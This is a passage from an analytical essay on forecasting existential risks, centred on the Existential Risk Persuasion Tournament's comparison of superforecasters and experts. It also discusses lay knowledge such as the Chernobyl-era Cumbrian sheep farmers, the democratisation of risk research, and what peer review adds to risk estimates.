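Participants first made their forecasts in private. The organisers then put them in separate teams of superforecasters and of experts from all the fields. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at other teams' forecasts. People could revise their numbers at each stage and had to explain them in writing. The explanations came to more than five million words.

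Every participant estimated the chances of a catastrophe and of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that the human population fell below 5,000. Participants also answered a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. The organisers spent about six months on the definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from an annoyance to extinction.

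Participants could earn bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for accurate short-term forecasts, from funds the organisers set aside in advance. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. For the long-term questions, participants earned money by predicting what superforecasters and experts would say.

They also gave their own estimates on those distant questions, with no reward attached. Karger says the report mainly uses these unrewarded estimates. They therefore had no financial reason to move the headline figures closer to what others believed, but also no direct financial reason to think hard about their answers.

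### The estimates for 2100

These are the medians at the end of the tournament. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are the specialists in that subject.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | 6 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
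| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.0043% | 1 |

According to the institute's announcement, the groups were furthest apart on AI and most similar on nuclear war. That is true of the difference in percentage points, but the ratio between their estimates is almost as large for nuclear extinction as for AI. Which comparison matters depends on how the estimates are used. For either risk, multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake gives a result seven or eight times as large with the experts' figures as with the superforecasters'. Someone who wants to keep every risk below 1% needs the absolute levels, and will worry only about AI.

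The two groups' agreement on asteroid risk, in the last row of the table, shows that experts don't inflate every small probability. But both groups could look up astronomers' published estimates of how often large asteroids hit the Earth. Experts may still inflate small probabilities when they have nothing to base them on.

*The Extinction Tournament*, Astral Codex Ten's commentary on the results, also suggests that the two groups disagreed mainly about events without precedent. History suggests roughly a 20% chance of a severe natural pandemic by 2100. Experts estimated 8% and superforecasters 4%, and both could reasonably argue that medicine has improved. On climate change, the two groups largely agreed about how much the world would warm.

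The medians also show at which step the groups disagree. For AI, the experts' median for extinction is a quarter of their median for catastrophe, and the superforecasters' is a little under a fifth. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what individual forecasters believe, but these fractions are close enough to suggest that the two groups hold similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction (P₂ in Baum's formula). They disagree mostly about whether there will be a catastrophe (P₁).

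The superforecasters thought nuclear war was the most likely cause of a catastrophe, at 4%, but they put the chance of it causing extinction at only about a fiftieth of that. Astral Codex Ten suggests this is because people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive a nuclear war, whereas a hostile AI could search for survivors.

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from engineered pathogens at 0.8% and the chance of extinction at 0.01%. For natural pathogens, they gave 1% and 0.0018%. These figures deserve less confidence than the others because participants gave them in a single survey after the main tournament, without debating the subject in teams. The organisers kept the questions out of the tournament because their funders feared that discussing them might spread dangerous information.

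Ord's 3% estimate for engineered pandemics is about 300 times the superforecasters' figure, whereas his 0.1% for nuclear war is close to theirs. His estimates run to 2120 and include outcomes short of extinction, but these differences apply to both hazards, so they are unlikely to explain why the gap is so much larger for pandemics.

The superforecasters' medians for extinction by AI, nuclear war, pandemics and natural causes add up to about 0.47%, less than half of the 1% they gave for extinction from any cause. The difference may partly reflect dangers that nobody listed. It may also be partly an artefact, since medians need not add up and people tend to pick round numbers when they mean "very unlikely".

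### Why few people changed their minds

Only the AI forecasts clearly moved. In the first stage, AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the last stage, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger notes that the change is statistically significant only if one treats the forecasts as independent, which they weren't, and that news about AI safety at the time may have contributed.

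Some of the reasons lie in how the tournament worked. Astral Codex Ten quotes Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, who thought the organisers had asked participants to persuade each other on far too many questions. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. In the comments on the institute's announcement, another participant said he spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. His dozen teammates mostly used anonymous usernames. A third participant said they kept wanting to set up a call.

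The arguments were sometimes poor. Karger saw an expert justify a forecast by citing Ord's book, and a superforecaster reply that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence. Neither developed the argument further. McCluskey found that many superforecasters regarded recent progress in AI as another round of hype, and he had not prepared to argue against that view.

Better conditions would probably have helped, but a later study suggests only a little. In the institute's project with 22 people who disagreed about AI, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject. By the end they could explain each other's views but had hardly changed their own.

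Karger and colleagues offer a psychological explanation for the stalemate. It would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for what they already believed, on questions too far in the future for anyone to prove them wrong. As evidence, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates of it.

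People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. This suggests that the disagreement was about something broader than AI, such as how fragile civilisation is or how well governments respond to danger. A few months of comments about language models are unlikely to change such a view, and someone who has spent decades forming one isn't necessarily irrational to keep it.

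### The people who predicted others best

Participants who were good at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates of risk, and the difference was large. Hadshar reports these medians for extinction caused by AI by 2100:

| | Everyone in the group | Best fifth at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% (88 people) | 0.088% (16 people) |
| AI experts | 3% (29 people) | 0.24% (5 people) |

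These lower figures deserve extra weight if people who are better at predicting their colleagues' estimates are also better at predicting the world. Some evidence supports this link for short-term questions, but none does for distant ones. Even if it holds, a median of five people's estimates is unreliable.

Hadshar also found that superforecasters were better than experts at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, but no better at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent years discussing forecasts with each other, so their advantage may have come from knowing their friends' opinions.

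The link between good prediction and low risk estimates could arise even if everyone were equally skilled. Suppose that everyone assumes others think much as they do, and that the score depends on the distance in percentage points. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% and expects AI experts to say the same misses their median of about 3% by 3 points, while someone who believes 30% misses it by 27. When most answers are close to zero, sceptics can't miss by much, so they will take the top places.

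### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On these, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields had nearly identical accuracy, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*. The most accurate group of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations ahead of the least accurate, a difference that was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the third percentile.

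However, both groups failed to beat two very simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. The rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

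The two groups were equally accurate on average because two differences between them roughly cancelled out. AI progressed faster than either group expected, but the experts underestimated it by less. The table shows the probability that each group had given to what happened on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

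| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold level at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On each line, the experts gave the actual outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The four results are far from independent, since anyone who expected rapid progress in language models would have done well on all of them. Together they may be little stronger evidence than a single line of the table, whereas multiplying the ratios as if the results were independent would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. Even the experts gave the Olympiad result less than one chance in ten.

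Both groups also forecast how much developers would spend on the largest single AI experiment by 2024. Superforecasters predicted $35 million and experts predicted $65 million. By mid-2023, a leak had already put the cost of training GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at $63 million.

Experts did worse than superforecasters at forecasting climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

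In all these examples, the experts expected more change than the superforecasters did. This made them look better in a field that changed quickly and worse in one that changed slowly. A general tendency to expect change would also raise a person's estimate of the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, but the resolved questions don't show whether that tendency makes forecasts more or less accurate overall.

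The institute compared participants' short-term accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 to learn whether accurate forecasters hold different views about the distant future. So far it has found correlations close to zero, none of them significant. I would not read this as proof that skill is irrelevant to such estimates, if only because accuracy was measured on 38 questions where predicting no change does well, which makes it hard to identify the skilled forecasters. But neither optimists nor pessimists can cite their accuracy scores as support for their views.

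### Where the disagreement about AI lies

The forecasts only partly support the idea that superforecasters worry less about AI because they expect less from it. Experts expected a system with a long list of advanced abilities to exist by 2046, and superforecasters by 2060. Experts expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and superforecasters by 2050. These differences are modest given that the two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed eightfold. They disagreed far more about economic effects. Experts saw a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters saw a 2% to 3% chance.

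A survey after the tournament tested the idea more directly. It asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Hadshar gives these medians for the people who answered:

| Extinction caused by AI, or extinction given AGI | AI experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 2% | 0.225% | 9 |
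| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 7% | 3% | 2 |

The gap narrows only a little if AGI is assumed to arrive, but a great deal if the forecast period is extended by a century. The follow-up survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the tournament's own forecasts also show the gap narrowing over longer periods. The experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, 37 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100.

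*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's report on its study of the 22 people who disagreed about AI, supports the same conclusion. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. (Karger gave slightly different figures in the interview.) Yet both sides thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant areas.

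The organisers then asked how likely AI was to cause any of a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including the loss of half the human population together with a large fall in wellbeing. The concerned group said 40% and the sceptics 30%. These estimates are close partly because the definition is wider, but a 30% estimate still means that the sceptics take the danger seriously, though they expect it to arrive slowly.

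The institute started with four possible explanations for the disagreement: the participants had not properly engaged with each other, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different views of the world in general. Karger thinks the study counts against the first two and supports the other two. Neither side expected events before 2030 to bring them much closer together. Some events would still change one side's estimates. A war between major powers, for instance, would make the worried group much more worried, perhaps because governments at war would spend heavily on AI.

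### Larger and later groups of experts

The tournament had only about 30 AI experts, many of whom had come through networks concerned with existential risk, so their 3% estimate might reflect how they were recruited more than the risk from AI. Surveys by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, provide a check on that estimate. AI Impacts sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences. The survey reused nearly all the questions from a 2016 survey and ran from June to August 2022, while the tournament was under way.

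Grace and colleagues ran the next survey in the series in 2023, and the median estimate was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. That outcome is broader than extinction, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But the tournament's experts evidently didn't give higher estimates than AI researchers at large, so unusual recruitment is unlikely to be the main reason they differed from superforecasters.

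The same surveys show how fast expert opinion can change. In 2022, the 738 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by about 2060; a year later, the date was 2047. ChatGPT was released between the two surveys, a month after the tournament closed. When the institute contacted a few of its forecasters again in May 2023, most kept their earlier estimates of risk. But by Astral Codex Ten's count, Metaculus users raised their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 6% in the summer of 2022 to 15% a year later.

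One-off surveys can't track such changes in the same people, so in June 2025 the institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of the same participants. The first three rounds covered general progress in AI, its use in scientific discovery, and its adoption and effects on society.

Readers can easily misunderstand the results of such a panel. In an early example, the Forecasting Research Institute described several scenarios for 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later say that the one with rapid progress was the closest match. It reported a figure of 23%, which many readers would take as the chance of rapid progress. But an expert should answer 23% whether she is certain that 23% of her colleagues will choose that scenario or sees a 23% chance that all of them will and a 77% chance that none will. The institute reworded the result after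 criticism from a reader who writes as titotal, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP*.

### Deferring to one group or the other

The case for relying on superforecasters is that they have shown over several years that they can assign sensible probabilities to uncertain events, have no career invested in a particular danger, and may be less prone to the groupthink of a small field. The tournament weakens the first point. Superforecasters did no better than experts on the 38 resolved questions, and they did worse on AI, where the two groups' estimates of risk differ most in absolute terms.

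Not all good forecasters share the superforecasters' low estimates. A reader of the institute's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in another forecasting contest, including the Samotsvety group and the combined forecast from Metaculus, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admits to agreeing with these forecasters and to having picked only a handful of examples. In summer 2022 the Metaculus forecast for the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 was 30%, compared with the superforecasters' 9%, perhaps because the site attracts people who already worry about catastrophes.

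The case for relying on experts is that the future may not resemble the past on which superforecasters built their record. If a technology is changing quickly, the people closest to it should notice first. The results on the AI questions only partly support this, because the experts also underestimated progress. The results on climate technology suggest that the argument may not hold in every field. The tournament's experts were also not always close to the technology. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met, and thought he knew as much about AI risk as they did.

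More importantly, the experts' advantage is in forecasting the abilities of AI systems, and most of the disagreement about extinction by 2100 remains when both groups assume that AGI has arrived. Being right about a mathematics benchmark is a reason to trust someone's next forecast about benchmarks, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of whether governments will regulate in time, whether companies will hand control to systems they don't understand, or how long a catastrophe would take to unfold.

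Karger warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two medians. Both groups may be bad at estimating small probabilities, in which case the risk could be far below 0.38%. The study could also have missed people with very low or very high estimates. Three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought the risks too small to be worth their time, and some very worried experts may have been too busy working to prevent a disaster to spend weeks on forecasts.

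He suggests putting both groups' numbers into a calculation to see whether the conclusion changes. Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether scientific research does more good than harm, and found that much depended on whose forecasts he used. In such a case, the answer remains uncertain.

In other cases the choice between the groups matters less. The organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 for reducing existential risks and how they would assign 100 new researchers. Both groups gave AI the largest share each time, although their estimates of the probability of extinction differed eightfold. When asked to imagine spending $50 billion in a world that had so far spent nothing, superforecasters ranked AI first before the tournament and second, behind nuclear war, afterwards.

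## What can people outside the recognised expert groups contribute?

People other than hazard scientists, existential-risk researchers, superforecasters and engineers might contribute facts they know from their work or from where they live, scenarios that specialists have missed, views about which outcomes would be catastrophic, or numerical probabilities. Each kind of contribution needs a different check. Anyone can test a factual claim, such as one about sheep or soil, by going to look, and specialists can ask whether each step of a scenario is possible. A survey can show how many people hold a view about which outcomes would be catastrophic, but not whether they are right. Probabilities need to be scored for accuracy, which is difficult.

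### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria in northern England, where farmers graze sheep on open land. In *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, the sociologist Brian Wynne (1992) used interviews with these farmers to study how they judged the scientists who advised them.

Officials first said that the fallout would have no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep from the affected areas, but scientists expected the ban to last only three weeks. Nisbet (2026), in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, explains that they expected this because lambs excrete caesium quickly, and the level in their meat halves about every 12 days. In May the agriculture ministry had found lamb with 1,500 becquerels (a unit of radioactivity) per kilogram,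 above the limit of 1,000. A lamb at 1,500 that took in no more caesium would fall to about 450 in three weeks.

The forecast assumed that the soil would bind the caesium and keep it out of new grass. That happens in the alkaline clay of the lowlands, where scientists had studied it. But the fells have acid, peaty soil, where caesium stays mobile and plant roots take it up again, so the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the government extended the ban indefinitely, and some farms remained under restrictions for 26 years.

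The farmers did not discover the mistake about the soil. It came to light over the next two years, as people investigated why the readings stayed high. Some ecologists later told Wynne they had known about the problem and warned the government, which ignored them. They said this after the event, and *Thirty years after the Chernobyl accident* (2016) lists the long-term availability of caesium among the main things specialists learned from the disaster. But if the ecologists were right, the missing knowledge was in another scientific discipline, not on the farms.

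The farmers knew how hill farming works. Scientists advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass of the valleys. But valley grass is scarce, and one farmer said that the land would be "reduced to a desert in days", with the damage carrying over into the next year's lambs. An official expected caesium levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer told Wynne that he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw.

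An experiment with bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, comes closest to testing the farmers' knowledge, because they made a prediction that could have proved wrong. Scientists spread bentonite at different concentrations on fenced plots and measured the sheep on each. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists went ahead but later quietly abandoned the trial for the reasons the farmers had given. Wynne reports no measurements from it.

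The farmers' record is more mixed on where the caesium came from. Many suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear complex that had a serious fire in 1957, about which the authorities had kept a great deal secret. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134 distinguished the two sources. It was about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl and about ten to one in material from Sellafield, which was older and had lost more of its caesium-134 because that isotope decays much faster. Officials later admitted that only about half of the caesium came from Chernobyl, and the rest from other sources, including the 1957 fire and nuclear weapons tests. So the farmers who thought Chernobyl had added to older contamination were right, but some had wrongly ruled out Chernobyl altogether. Past secrecy gave the farmers good reason to doubt the official account, but it was not evidence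 of how much caesium came from each source.

The farmers also asked the ministry for measurements taken on the fell tops before Chernobyl. The ministry first sent a document with only later data, then some earlier data from the coast. According to Nisbet, nobody had measured the nearby uplands. Asking such a question takes no specialist knowledge, and this one showed how little evidence officials had for saying the fells had been clean.

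Over the following years farmers began to help with the monitoring and discuss the results. In 1997 independent scientists consulted them about alternatives, such as giving sheep Prussian blue, a compound that reduces how much caesium they absorb. Farmers and other interested groups rejected many of the proposals, partly because these might harm the reputation of upland lamb as a natural product.

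The restrictions ended in 2012 for a different reason. The Food Standards Agency had measured sheep in the summers of 2010 and 2011 and estimated the exposure of someone who eats a large quantity of lamb. Nisbet gives the highest estimate as 0.21 millisieverts a year, about a fifth of the level commonly used as a benchmark for long-term exposure. The farmers could say which controls were workable, but it took specialists to show that controls were no longer needed. (Nisbet relies on Wynne for much of the farmers' side of the story, so her chapter doesn't independently confirm it.)

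### How far does the example reach?

Collins and Evans (2002), in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms. They would call people like the hill farmers in Wynne's study experience-based experts, who have no certificates but belong to small specialist groups. On this view, the study supports asking hill farmers about sheep, but not asking a random sample of the public about caesium.

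Other studies have reached similar results. *Making systematic sense of public discontents with expert knowledge* describes many cases in which local people's knowledge was more sensitive to local conditions than the experts' accounts. But researchers who study public discontent with experts will naturally find cases where experts were wrong. Disputes in which the locals were mistaken probably attract fewer sociologists, so we can't tell from these studies how often local knowledge is right.

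Durant (2008) objects that Wynne and others in this literature portray lay people as able to reflect on their own position and experts as unable to. Wynne's 1992 article is less one-sided in places. He accepts that scientists reflect on the limits of their work, and suggests that any social group may do so only when somebody criticises it.

People outside the recognised expert groups may have local knowledge of things that could contribute to human extinction, though nobody has local knowledge of extinction itself. A laboratory technician may know which safety rules her colleagues skip, and an engineer at a power company may know which spare part takes a year to arrive. Inspectors can check such claims. A risk analyst who estimates the chance of a laboratory accident from the official procedures alone will miss what the technician knows.

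### Scenarios that specialists miss

The farmers' warning about next year's lambs was a small scenario in which a safety measure used up the grass and the shortage weakened the breeding flock. Officials had considered the caesium but not the effects of their own advice. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) similarly argue that existential risk researchers focus too much on finding a single hazard that could kill everyone, and too little on how hazards, weak infrastructure and people's responses combine.

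One example is a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. If a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption stopped the spraying for a long time, the warming it had masked would return quickly, on top of the first disaster. The spraying could therefore make a catastrophe worse, even though it may not look like one in itself. Researchers thought of this scenario, but people who run ports, hospitals or electricity grids are well placed to think of others, because they see which systems depend on each other and what happens when one fails.

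Specialists can check whether every step of a proposed scenario is possible and whether something like it has happened on a smaller scale, but they learn much less about how likely the scenario is. If ten outsiders each suggest a new route to disaster, readers may raise their estimates because the stories are vivid, even though the world is no more dangerous than before.

### Extended peer communities

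Wynne wanted scientific institutions to accept criticism from "socially extended peer groups" beyond the specialists in a field. The idea is close to the extended peer community, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in the early 1990s. They used the term post-normal science for research on problems where facts are uncertain, values are in dispute, stakes are high and decisions are urgent. Other specialists can judge whether a result is good enough in ordinary research, but for post-normal problems Funtowicz and Ravetz wanted people with a stake in the decision to help judge the quality of the evidence. These people could also bring "extended facts", such as local observations, community surveys or leaked documents.

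Members of an extended peer community can ask whether the scientists are answering the right question, whether findings from one place apply in another, and whether the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand. They can do this without putting measurements to a vote. The farmers made this sort of criticism when they objected to the fenced plots.

Existential risk seems to be a post-normal problem, but extinction would affect everyone alive, so having a stake doesn't narrow down whom to invite. Collins and Evans call this the problem of extension. Once scientists accept that some people without degrees have relevant knowledge, they need a principled limit on whom to include. Collins and Evans would admit people with relevant experience to the technical discussion and treat the public's political rights as a separate matter.

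### How IPBES uses Indigenous and local knowledge

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has turned part of this idea into a procedure. In 2017 its member governments adopted an approach to Indigenous and local knowledge that covers every stage of an assessment. At the start, assessment authors discuss the questions with Indigenous peoples and local communities. They gather material from published studies, community reports and open calls for contributions, and hold dialogue workshops with the people who have the knowledge. Some of these people later review drafts, and IPBES aims to share the results with the communities. The approach also includes the principle of free, prior and informed consent.

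Validation involves more than testing each claim against scientific data. In 2014 Maria Tengö and colleagues described a "multiple evidence base", an idea that has influenced work at IPBES. Each community checks its knowledge in its own way, for instance by consulting elders or other hunters. That knowledge is then compared with the scientific evidence to find where the two agree, complement each other or conflict.

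Local knowledge is useful on subjects that people have watched for decades, such as the decline of a fish stock, especially where no scientist kept records. If two communities with no contact report the same decline, that is good evidence of it. Comparing local and scientific accounts can reveal a disagreement but doesn't settle it.

Some of the same communities may know things that matter for survival after a global catastrophe, because they feed themselves with little imported fuel or fertiliser. Researchers could check how many people a given area supports in this way. They would need to be more careful when applying the result to a nuclear winter, since methods that work in a familiar climate could fail in one nobody has farmed in.

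### Whose values define a catastrophe?

Cremer and Kemp's main argument, republished as a book chapter in 2024, is that the study of existential risk rests on values that most people don't share. They call the dominant way of thinking the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three schools of thought. Transhumanists see value in people becoming something more than human. Total utilitarians want to maximise total wellbeing, which can mean creating many more happy people. Strong longtermists think that, at least in some situations, we should choose whatever has the best effects on the distant future.

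In Bostrom's detailed account, humanity suffers an existential catastrophe if it never reaches technological maturity. A billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would therefore count as one, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find this odd.

The definition of existential catastrophe affects the probabilities researchers report. Suppose two researchers agree that there is a 2% chance of extinction this century and a separate 10% chance that technology stagnates for good. If only one of them counts stagnation as an existential catastrophe, that researcher will report 12% and the other 2%, even though they agree on how likely each outcome is.

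Members of the public know better than anyone which futures they would want, though they may have no special insight into which are best. There is little evidence so far on what they think. Cremer and Kemp cite one study that found some overlap between lay people's intuitions and the arguments of existential-risk scholars, though the result depended heavily on how the survey framed its questions. They accept that an unpopular view can be correct. They propose studying the probability of extinction separately from the ethics of what would be lost. In the example, both researchers would then report 2% for extinction and 10% for stagnation, and readers could decide whether to add the two figures.

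### Accuracy and legitimacy

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for democratising the field. They think decisions about humanity's future belong to everyone, that diverse groups judge more accurately, and that democracies can stop harmful measures. On accuracy, they argue that scholars who resemble each other fill gaps in the evidence with shared assumptions, and that a more diverse field would make better predictions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. They also cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used this work to argue that inclusive democracies will on average choose better than a wise few.

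Outsiders improve an average estimate when their errors offset those of the experts and aren't too large. Suppose the true probability of some disaster is 4%, and three experts say 1%, 2% and 3%, for a mean of 2%. An outsider who says 10% is further from the truth than any of them, but including her moves the mean to exactly 4%. If she had said 30%, the mean would have been 9%, and the group would have done better without her. Nobody can tell whether outsiders' errors meet these conditions in estimates of extinction risk.

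Hong and Page's model also describes a different task, in which group members search for a better solution to a shared problem and can all recognise one when they see it. Nobody can recognise a better estimate of the probability of extinction in this way. The model is more relevant to finding scenarios or faults in a plan. For example, if a farmer had pointed it out, the scientists might have seen that their fences would spoil the experiment.

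Cremer and Kemp argue that people who would bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it. They want policy recommendations to go through deliberative assemblies and then get approval from a wider group of citizens. They discuss Bostrom's suggestion that the world might need universal surveillance to stop small groups from using very destructive technologies. Some people would accept constant surveillance in return for more safety, while others would rather live with the danger. A better estimate of the danger would inform their choice, but they could still disagree about whether the added safety justified the surveillance.

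This argument holds even if the public is hopeless at forecasting, because citizens could take probabilities from specialists and still decide how much to give up to reduce a risk. Cremer and Kemp also expect voters to restrain extreme measures, and cite evidence that democracies prevent famines and make war less likely. But that evidence is about how governments behave, and voters can be cautious without judging risks accurately. Cremer and Kemp mention that many people complain the public is far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms.

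### The 2023 Statement on Pluralism

In May 2023 researchers met for a workshop on pluralism in existential risk studies. Eighteen of them later signed a statement, with Futerman as principal author, though not all of them endorsed every point. They called for more work from neglected disciplines such as anthropology and political science, more participation from outside the United States and northern Europe, and more care over publication practices. They also wanted the field to respect and include people not typically considered experts. Their main reason was that the evidence is too sparse to make a decisive case for any one approach, so the field should pursue several.

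Critics found the statement vague. One wanted lists of what deserved another look and what should stay neglected. Another pointed out that the signatories praised difference in general but would surely not welcome every group the field lacks. Futerman agreed that he did not want racists in the community, and said its members would have to negotiate the boundaries. He defended the vagueness as a way to unite people with different views and start a discussion. When pressed, he suggested studying what makes societies vulnerable, mapping how one failure leads to another, and examining the organisations that create the most risk.

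Those suggestions are reasonably specific, but academics could carry out these research programmes by themselves. They leave open which non-experts should take part and what anyone would ask them. It would be easier to judge a proposal to ask hospital staff how an intensive care unit runs out of oxygen.

A harder objection is that majority opinion can contradict good science. One critic argued that if most people rejected climate science and wanted to repeal all climate policy, a radical democrat would have to support them. Futerman conceded that he had not resolved the tension between democratic control and respect for expertise. He also doubted that anyone is an expert on existential risk, but this does not answer the objection, because there clearly are experts on climate change.

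A better reply uses Collins and Evans's distinction between expertise and political rights. A majority can decide how much to spend on slowing climate change, but its vote is not evidence about how fast the planet will warm. But voters who are wrong about the warming will probably choose to spend too little by their own standards. Cremer and Kemp's version of democracy includes deliberation as well as voting, which gives people a chance to correct such mistakes. They report that citizens often become more concerned and more willing to act when they deliberate. This may be because the participants learn something, or because the organisers' choice of speakers sways them.

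### Can a lay panel estimate a probability?

Cremer and Kemp's closest example of a lay panel on catastrophic risk is the citizens' assembly on climate change. These assemblies have recommended policy changes across many sectors, different incentives, and laws against ecocide (severe destruction of the environment). The recommendations don't show how accurately members judged the danger, because they can't be scored like forecasts, and Cremer and Kemp report no test of the members' accuracy.

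In surveys so far, educated members of the public have forecast far less accurately than the Persuasion Tournament's participants, and the public's estimates of extinction risk have changed enormously with the wording of the question. But respondents answered alone, without the briefings and discussions that an assembly provides.

Organisers could test whether discussion improves forecasts by giving a randomly chosen panel and a group of superforecasters the same questions about the next year or two, including many about rare events. Everyone would record an estimate before and after deliberating. If the panel's errors differed enough from the superforecasters', combining the two groups' estimates might be more accurate than using either group's alone. If the panel did badly, organisers would have good reason to leave its probabilities out of the average, but its members could still say which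 risks they are willing to run.

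## What does peer review add to a claim about existential risk?

Readers often give more weight to a probability if it comes from a peer-reviewed journal. This is partly justified, because reviewers keep out some bad papers and improve others. But they rarely examine the data behind a paper, and they can't supply evidence that nobody has. The two conflicting estimates of the risk from bird flu research, for example, appeared in the same journal six weeks apart.

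### What reviewers check

An editor who thinks a manuscript is worth considering usually sends it to two or three specialists. They judge whether the question is interesting, whether the method suits it, whether the conclusions follow and whether the authors know the earlier work. Machine learning conferences use a similar process on a larger scale and a fixed timetable. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* how NeurIPS handled 9,122 submissions in 2021 with more than 8,000 unpaid reviewers. Nearly every paper received at least three reviews, and authors had a week to respond to them.

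Reviewers normally work from the manuscript. Few rerun the code, go through the raw data or redo every derivation, since any of these could take longer than the rest of the review. The microbiology journal mBio's *2010 Instructions to Authors* (2010) required authors to make their original data available to the editor "if necessary", which suggests that editors didn't usually ask for it.

Reviewers more easily notice problems in the text itself. *Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic et al., 2015) compiled 240 estimates of how readily influenza spreads among ferrets and among people. In the published reviews, a reviewer objected that the paper used different definitions of transmission interchangeably. Finding both live virus and antibodies in an exposed ferret is much better evidence of infection than finding antibodies alone.

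Reviewers miss many errors even when the errors are visible on the page. In an experiment published in 2008, Schroter and colleagues inserted nine major errors into papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper. If three such reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to spot, there is a 36% chance that all three will miss a given error.

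### Acceptance as evidence

How much a reader should learn from a journal's decision depends on a likelihood ratio:

L = P(accepted | sound) / P(accepted | unsound).

Suppose a journal accepts 40% of sound papers and 10% of unsound ones (these rates are invented). Learning that the journal accepted a paper should then multiply a reader's odds that it is sound by 4. A reader who started at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, should move to 80%, or 4 to 1, and one who started at 10% should move to about 31%.

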